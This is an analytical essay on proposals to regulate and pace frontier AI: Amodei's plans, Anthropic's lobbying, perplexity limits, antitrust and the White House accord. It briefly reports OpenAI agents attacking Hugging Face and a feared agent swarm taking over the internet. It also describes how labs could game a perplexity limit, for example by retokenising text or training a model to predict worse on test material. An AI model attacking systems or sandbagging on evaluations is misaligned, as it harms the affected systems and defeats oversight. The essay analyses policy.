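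Amodei's November principles apply earlier in a model's life. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and a regulator could block either step. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers this to a cap on computing power. A qualified agency, such as CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, would set capability thresholds, and a model could pass one only if its safety and security had improved to match. Amodei proposed no values for the thresholds, so it is not yet clear which models the rule would stop.

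In an OpenAI essay published the same day, Altman and Brockman argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that something vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it were "perfectly aligned", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Such a limit is in principle stricter than Amodei's plan, which lets a developer keep going as long as its safeguards keep up. But Altman and Brockman called for shared standards without naming a law to create them or a body to enforce them, so their limit would for now bind only companies that chose to accept it.

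Any of these powers would need a capable agency to exercise it. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) commented on a federal framework centered on mandatory testing by CAISI before release. Under that framework, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The strength of the rule would therefore depend on how well CAISI could keep up with every new model. The institute also pointed out that there are only about five frontier labs, so the government might test their models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could.

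### How a compulsory wait would work

Amodei's most novel proposal is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more capable model to help develop later ones. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

Freedom Bunker reports his comparison with the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which keep a chain reaction from running away. The comparison works because a fixed wait takes up more of a short cycle than a long one. Suppose a new model does research twice as fast as its predecessor, and a lab has to use the predecessor until the wait is over. The table shows how long the lab needs to develop the next model if the work would take 120 days with the new model's help throughout, and if it would take 30 days. These numbers are invented.

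| Days of work with the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | 127 | 150 | 165 |
| 30 | 30 | 37 | 60 | 60 |

A 60-day wait lengthens the lab's schedule by a quarter at the slower pace and doubles it at the faster one. At the faster pace, a 90-day wait adds no further delay, because the lab has finished the next model with the old one's help by day 60. The new model then never contributes to its immediate successor, and people have had two months to study it. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying has much less effect at either pace, but it is long enough to show whether researchers can work around the restriction.

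Customers wouldn't notice any benefit from such a wait, and outsiders can't see which model a lab's researchers are using. Both r and v are therefore close to zero, and competition gives rivals almost no reason to copy it. A law could change this only with inspectors inside the companies, which is probably why Amodei also proposes compulsory embedded evaluators. The law would also need careful wording, because a lab could divide one large advance into several small ones, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last, or describe capability research as safety research. An evaluator who can read the lab's records might notice either.

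### Does Anthropic lobby for the law it needs?

If a race to the top needs minimum legal standards, a company that champions the race should be working to get them enacted. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner who published a long criticism of Anthropic in 2025, argues that the company has often worked against such standards. His examples include SB 1047, a stronger Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and the RAISE Act.

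Anthropic asked for changes to California's SB 1047 that would have limited the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After the bill was amended, Anthropic told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In June 2025 Jack Clark said that New York's RAISE Act might impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor, technical violations, which he called a real risk to smaller companies. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, answered that he had designed it not to apply to small companies. The legislature had approved fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, and the final version cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Much of the industry disliked the bill, so Clark's complaint isn't enough to show that Anthropic caused the cut.

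Amodei describes Anthropic's record very differently. In June 2026 he listed SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as laws that Anthropic had helped to pass. In the reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reprinted, he wrote that the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than California adopted and was "not the limiting factor". His claims are compatible with Samin's, because a company can try to soften a bill in one year and support a milder one in the next. Together, the two accounts suggest that Anthropic has been most reliable in supporting disclosure, which requires little extra work because it already publishes so much, and that its record on enforcement is more mixed.

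The leaked draft fits this pattern. Anthropic had every reason to know that voluntary promises fail under pressure, having dropped one itself in February 2026. Yet its draft gave officials less power than a bill already before the House. The draft would have stopped the Commerce Department from setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because it also overrode state laws, only another act of Congress could have produced stronger rules. In a post Hashim quoted, Calvin, who works for the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and argued that it probably made a dangerous model harder for a court to restrict than it is today.

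Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less hostile. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had offered, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. He thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act by keeping auditors in place continuously and giving them better access to information. Hashim also praised the draft's sections on security and automated AI research.

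Bullock, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, offered the most sympathetic explanation for the weak enforcement. He said that Anthropic reduced the powers a president could most easily use against a company he disliked. Anthropic had good reason to worry. The Pentagon had excluded it in February, and in June the government used export controls to make it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The draft would have stopped any official from doing that again without a judge.

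Mowshowitz accepts part of this explanation but concludes, more harshly, that Anthropic fears rules enforced against itself more than it fears a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. The two fears call for different safeguards, and a bill could address both. It could let officials suspend a model at once and require a court to review the order within days. A company facing a political vendetta would then lose sales for a short time. Under Anthropic's draft, the public would remain exposed to the model while the department prepared its case. In July, OpenAI's agents carried out their attack on Hugging Face within three days.

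Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded quickly to the criticism, saying that the draft translated existing proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wanted, including newer ideas from Amodei's September essay. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes Cimino's promise to revise the section on state law so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure a lab can shut down a model. Mowshowitz was unimpressed, arguing that people who circulate a bill are showing Congress what they would accept.

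By the end of November, Amodei was publicly asking for most of what the draft had lacked. The Business Times reports that Democrats had meanwhile won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, which made a strong law more likely. A cynic could say that Anthropic asked for more once it expected Congress to demand more anyway. The company could equally say that it had listened to its critics and that September's ideas had needed time. Publishing an essay is much easier than lobbying for a particular bill, so the better evidence will be whether Anthropic supports legal text that lets a regulator stop Anthropic's own training runs.

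### Would the rules protect the leaders?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and now chair of the president's council of science advisers, thinks Anthropic asks for too much regulation, and for selfish reasons. In October 2025 he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry, or its largest firms, gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him in August calling a testing agency a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait in line for licences. He expects developers to wait for their models to be approved while Chinese companies catch up.

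Compliance costs are the simplest part of the capture argument. If a law cost every covered developer $20 million a year in testing, reports and lawyers, a company with $65 billion in revenue would spend 0.03% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million would spend a fifth. The large company might welcome the law even if it had no interest in safety. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic has a commercial motive, because it needs to keep the oligopoly it belongs to unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate.

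Amodei replies that the regulation he has supported applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". How far a law does this depends largely on where it sets its threshold for the computation used in training. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes a critic who found that sample legislation from Anthropic set the threshold at 10²⁵ calculations, although the leading models now use about 10²⁷. SB 53 and RAISE use 10²⁶. As computing gets cheaper, a start-up could cross the 10²⁵ threshold with a hundredth of the computation used for the leading models. This is a strong objection to that number but a minor one to regulation in general, because legislators can add a revenue test, as California did in SB 53. Its $500 million minimum would exempt the start-up from most of the law's duties, whatever it trained.

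Sacks made a broader case in a September post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down, saying they had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission. If they waited for their preferred rules, he wrote, people would know this was another attempt at regulatory capture. He also argued that product liability and customers already punish companies whose models behave dangerously.

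Both labs slowed down somewhat without a law, so Sacks was partly right. But his argument is weakest for a developer that competition on safety doesn't influence. Anthropic can hold back its own model but can't make xAI do the same, and a lab that expects its rivals to continue has less reason to stop. Liability helps only when the victims can trace the harm and the company can pay for it. Sacks also objected to an approval process that would replace liability. Amodei agrees with him on this, since Amodei's November principles would keep companies liable.

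The choice of evaluators is a more serious problem. Sacks says that METR is too closely connected to Anthropic's investors and staff to police Anthropic's competitors. Hot Air goes further and treats the whole field of AI safety auditing as an extension of Anthropic. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic over its research threshold, which counts against Hot Air's claim, but a competitor could still reasonably object to an inspector with ties to its rival. Anthropic's draft bill would have made this worse by letting evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the labs they assessed. Bullock warned, in a post that Hashim quotes, that auditors would then compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. People who fear regulatory capture and people who want stricter safety rules should both prefer government inspectors, or licensed ones whom the labs neither choose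 nor pay.

Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the people who would hold its kill switch. This overlooks Amodei's June proposal, which tied the blocking power to specific risks and asked for protection against arbitrary decisions. But Le Pogam's concern is reasonable, because giving officials more power to stop a reckless lab also lets them do more to a careful one they dislike. Anthropic evidently shared this concern when it wrote the draft bill.

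## Agreements on pace between companies and between states

Speed is the hardest part of safety to leave to competition. A strict biology filter drives away some of a lab's customers, but delaying a whole model gives all of them a reason to try a rival's. This makes g, the gain from skipping a precaution, unusually large, and almost nothing offsets it because customers don't pay for the delay.

An agreement can reduce g for every lab at once, but only if the labs would soon detect cheating. Suppose, as an invented example, that several labs agree to wait three months before training their next models, that waiting costs each lab $1 billion, and that each month of head start is worth another $1 billion. A lab that secretly trains for all three months gains $4 billion by cheating. If the others find out after two weeks and start training too, it gains only $1.5 billion. The penalty for cheating,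 or the lab's own fear of an accident, has to outweigh that gain. This is why Amodei's plan for pacing starts with embedded evaluators, who could check whether a lab was keeping its promises.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported. The signatories included Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Willison later counted 1,324 signatures.

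The letter asked for tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Such a modest request was easy to support, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories also acknowledged that no lab could realistically slow down alone. As AI workers, they were well placed to judge this, but the belief also gave them a reason to keep building.

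Amodei went further six weeks later and called for an immediate slowdown. In his September essay, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if the industry used that time for alignment work.

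The second step of Amodei's plan is for companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. The third is to extend coordination to authoritarian states, as far as democracies can verify it. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. Agreeing in principle was easy because nobody had yet named a limit that would stop a particular model. Amodei thinks regulation would work better than a voluntary pact because it would cover companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*).

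### Pachocki's proposal for a shared limit

On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki suggested a way to define the limit. Labs would compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and agree on levels that none would cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To calculate perplexity, take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For n tokens,

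perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, and the perplexity is the square root of 16, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. With natural logarithms, which AI researchers normally use, a perplexity of 4 becomes about 1.39 and a perplexity of 2 becomes about 0.69. OpenAI tested its models on some of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. The figures below come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

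| Log-perplexity | Model | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Several later models | Sharp improvements in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A recent model | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | None announced | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

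A lab can track perplexity while it trains a model, so it could stop before crossing a limit, whereas many dangerous abilities are discovered only when someone tests the finished model. Unlike a limit on computing power, a perplexity limit would also account for better algorithms, which let a lab build a stronger model with the same computing power.

But the number can't tell labs which abilities will appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, said that nobody had predicted where each capability would fall on OpenAI's graph. The labs would have to choose a limit without knowing which abilities would appear just beyond it. Pachocki named no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted. A week later, OpenAI added that permission to pass the first threshold should depend on how well people can monitor the models, because monitoring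 has become harder as models have grown more capable.

### How a lab could get round a perplexity limit

Companies usually want their models to score well on tests, but under a perplexity limit, a lab near the threshold would want its model to look worse. Changing the tokens is one way to do this. In the example above, the model gave the whole text a probability of 1/16. If a lab divides that text into four tokens instead of two and the probability stays the same, perplexity falls from 4 to 2. A lab could likewise raise perplexity by using longer tokens, without making its model any weaker.

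As a remedy, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested measuring how well a model predicts each byte of text, however the lab divides it. Labs could still game this measure in other ways. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, points out that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Evaluators would notice such a crude trick, but they might not notice if a lab trained its model to predict slightly worse on the kinds of text used in the test. To catch this, they would need secret test material from many fields. They would also need to compare the score with the model's other abilities, since a model that predicts text badly but solves research problems would deserve a closer look.

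Labs can also evade the purpose of the limit without cheating. Perplexity measures the base model that pretraining produces, but much of a model's ability comes from later training and from the time it spends reasoning before it answers. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki acknowledges this. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would hardly have slowed OpenAI during that time. It would matter more now, because OpenAI's scores have improved quickly since GPT-5.3.

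Ivanov estimated how much a limit would slow progress. He compared 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the scores of the best downloadable models rose by 13.3. If this holds for the leading labs, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might well be smaller, because labs that could no longer improve their base models would probably move money and researchers to later training.

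Microsoft clearly followed OpenAI's example in publishing scores. Suleyman thanked OpenAI for leading the way and published a score of 0.819 for a Microsoft model on the same test, which OpenAI let Microsoft use. But publishing a score is much easier than stopping development when a model reaches a given score. Anthropic had not published its own score, and Mowshowitz and others urged it to. Mowshowitz thinks the company may have to wait until 14 December, when restrictions on what it can say after its share sale end.

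### Would an agreement to slow down be illegal?

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids unreasonable agreements between rivals to restrict trade. Rivals that agree to produce less can all charge more. In *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight warns that opponents could describe a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Private plaintiffs who win under the Act can collect three times their losses.

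The antitrust risk depends on what the labs agree to do. Nicholas Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* lists possible joint measures, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents, sharing computing power for safety work, setting technical standards, and pausing when a model crosses a danger threshold. The main worry about joint testing is that rivals will learn each other's commercial secrets. A joint pause is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent, because the labs would be agreeing not to make a better product.

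Legal uncertainty can discourage even the safer kinds of cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only models already on sale. It also cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure what they could legally share about rivals who copied their models' outputs.

When Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause in June 2026, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection, but Congress did not write it for companies that agree to hold research back. Felstead proposes that Congress protect safety cooperation with laws modelled on existing ones for information sharing and joint research, and that regulators publish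 guidance on what they will allow.

In September Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said the labs needed no waiver to talk about safety and that OpenAI had been discussing it with Anthropic and Google for weeks. Both could be right, because discussing safety tests is different from agreeing on when to train. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks the labs have more room to cooperate than one would gather from the debate.

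Even the public discussion led to a lawsuit. Within eight days of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging an agreement to slow AI. They built the complaint from the companies' own public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Even a weak complaint can make company lawyers cautious about the next meeting.

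### The cartel objection

Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He expected the regulation to keep out newcomers while the exemption let established companies cooperate. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules. Criticism came from both the right and the left. The American Conservative predicted an AI cartel, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the liberal Washington Monthly, called the request a ruse.

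Leading labs could benefit from an agreed delay. They could sell their existing models for longer and spend less on the next ones, and no member of the agreement could surprise them with a better product. But a limit only on capability would also help smaller companies, because those below the limit could keep improving until they caught up. The objection is therefore stronger against costly compliance rules, or standards the leaders write in private, than against the limit itself.

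Labs could answer some of the suspicion of collusion by leaving prices out of their talks, publishing what they agree to, letting any company join and having a government agency supervise them. A law that limited the pace directly would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law aren't colluding.

### What the White House accord settled

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

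The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Altman says the labs also agreed to set safety standards and best practices. These promises could make a careless company easier to spot, but none requires a company to train models more slowly. The Associated Press reported the same day that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

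Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. OpenAI linked its outside assessments in November to the accord, and Altman suggested a discussion of perplexity could further its goals. The accord gives the labs an official setting in which to agree on a limit, but they have not yet agreed on one.

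### How much time the American lead allows

An agreement among American companies can delay a dangerous model only until someone outside the agreement builds one. Suppose an American lab would reach a critical level of capability a year from now, and a Chinese lab 6 to 12 months later, which is Amodei's estimate of the American lead. If only the Americans slow down, the world gains at most those 6 to 12 months, however long the Americans wait. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, so in most cases his second step can't achieve that without the third.

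This calculation assumes that Chinese labs would keep up their pace. If they depend on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, they might slow down too, because they would have no stronger American models to copy. Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and he would combine pacing with chip export controls and limits on China's remote access to data centres, as Diario TI reports. Such measures could lengthen the American lead and so the time for safety work. They may also make China less willing to accept limits of its own, since it would be agreeing to stay behind.

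Open-weight models pose a different problem because anyone can download them. No agreement can recall a model once people have copied it, and its users can go on improving it. Ivanov compares the best open-weight models, which gained 13.3 points a year, with the leading models overall, which gained 16.6 by Epoch's estimate. On those figures, the leading labs could slow down by about a fifth before open-weight models began to catch up. Anthropic says it has never advocated banning open-weight models, but a long slowdown would make it harder to leave them out of an agreement.

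The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack by the other, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. Trump's opposition to slowing down makes an early limit unlikely.

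### Would a verified halt be better?

Some campaigners think slowing down is not enough. *AISN 65*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, reports that more than 50,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. Common Dreams reports that the bill by Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders would make a ban permanent.

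A halt might be easier to verify than pacing, because inspectors would check that nobody is training very large models rather than judge whether each model's safety has kept up with its abilities. A halt also doesn't require anyone to guess the last safe level of perplexity. But inspectors would need access to data centres in every country able to train such models, and they would have to look for ever smaller projects as better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power.

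Amodei says a halt would be undesirable, partly because of the medical benefits of AI. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to build smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI systems, such as rogue agents attacking infrastructure. In a passage Willison quotes, he adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". If a halt left out one capable country or company, everyone else would face its models without comparable defences.

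Amodei also calls a halt infeasible, but his own third step faces many of the same obstacles. Both need China's consent, an American president willing to accept limits, and a way to detect cheating. A slower pace may be easier to negotiate because each government would give up less and have less to gain from cheating. Governments that learned to verify a modest limit would have much of what they need to verify a stricter one, so people who want a halt and people who want a slower pace can support the same first steps.
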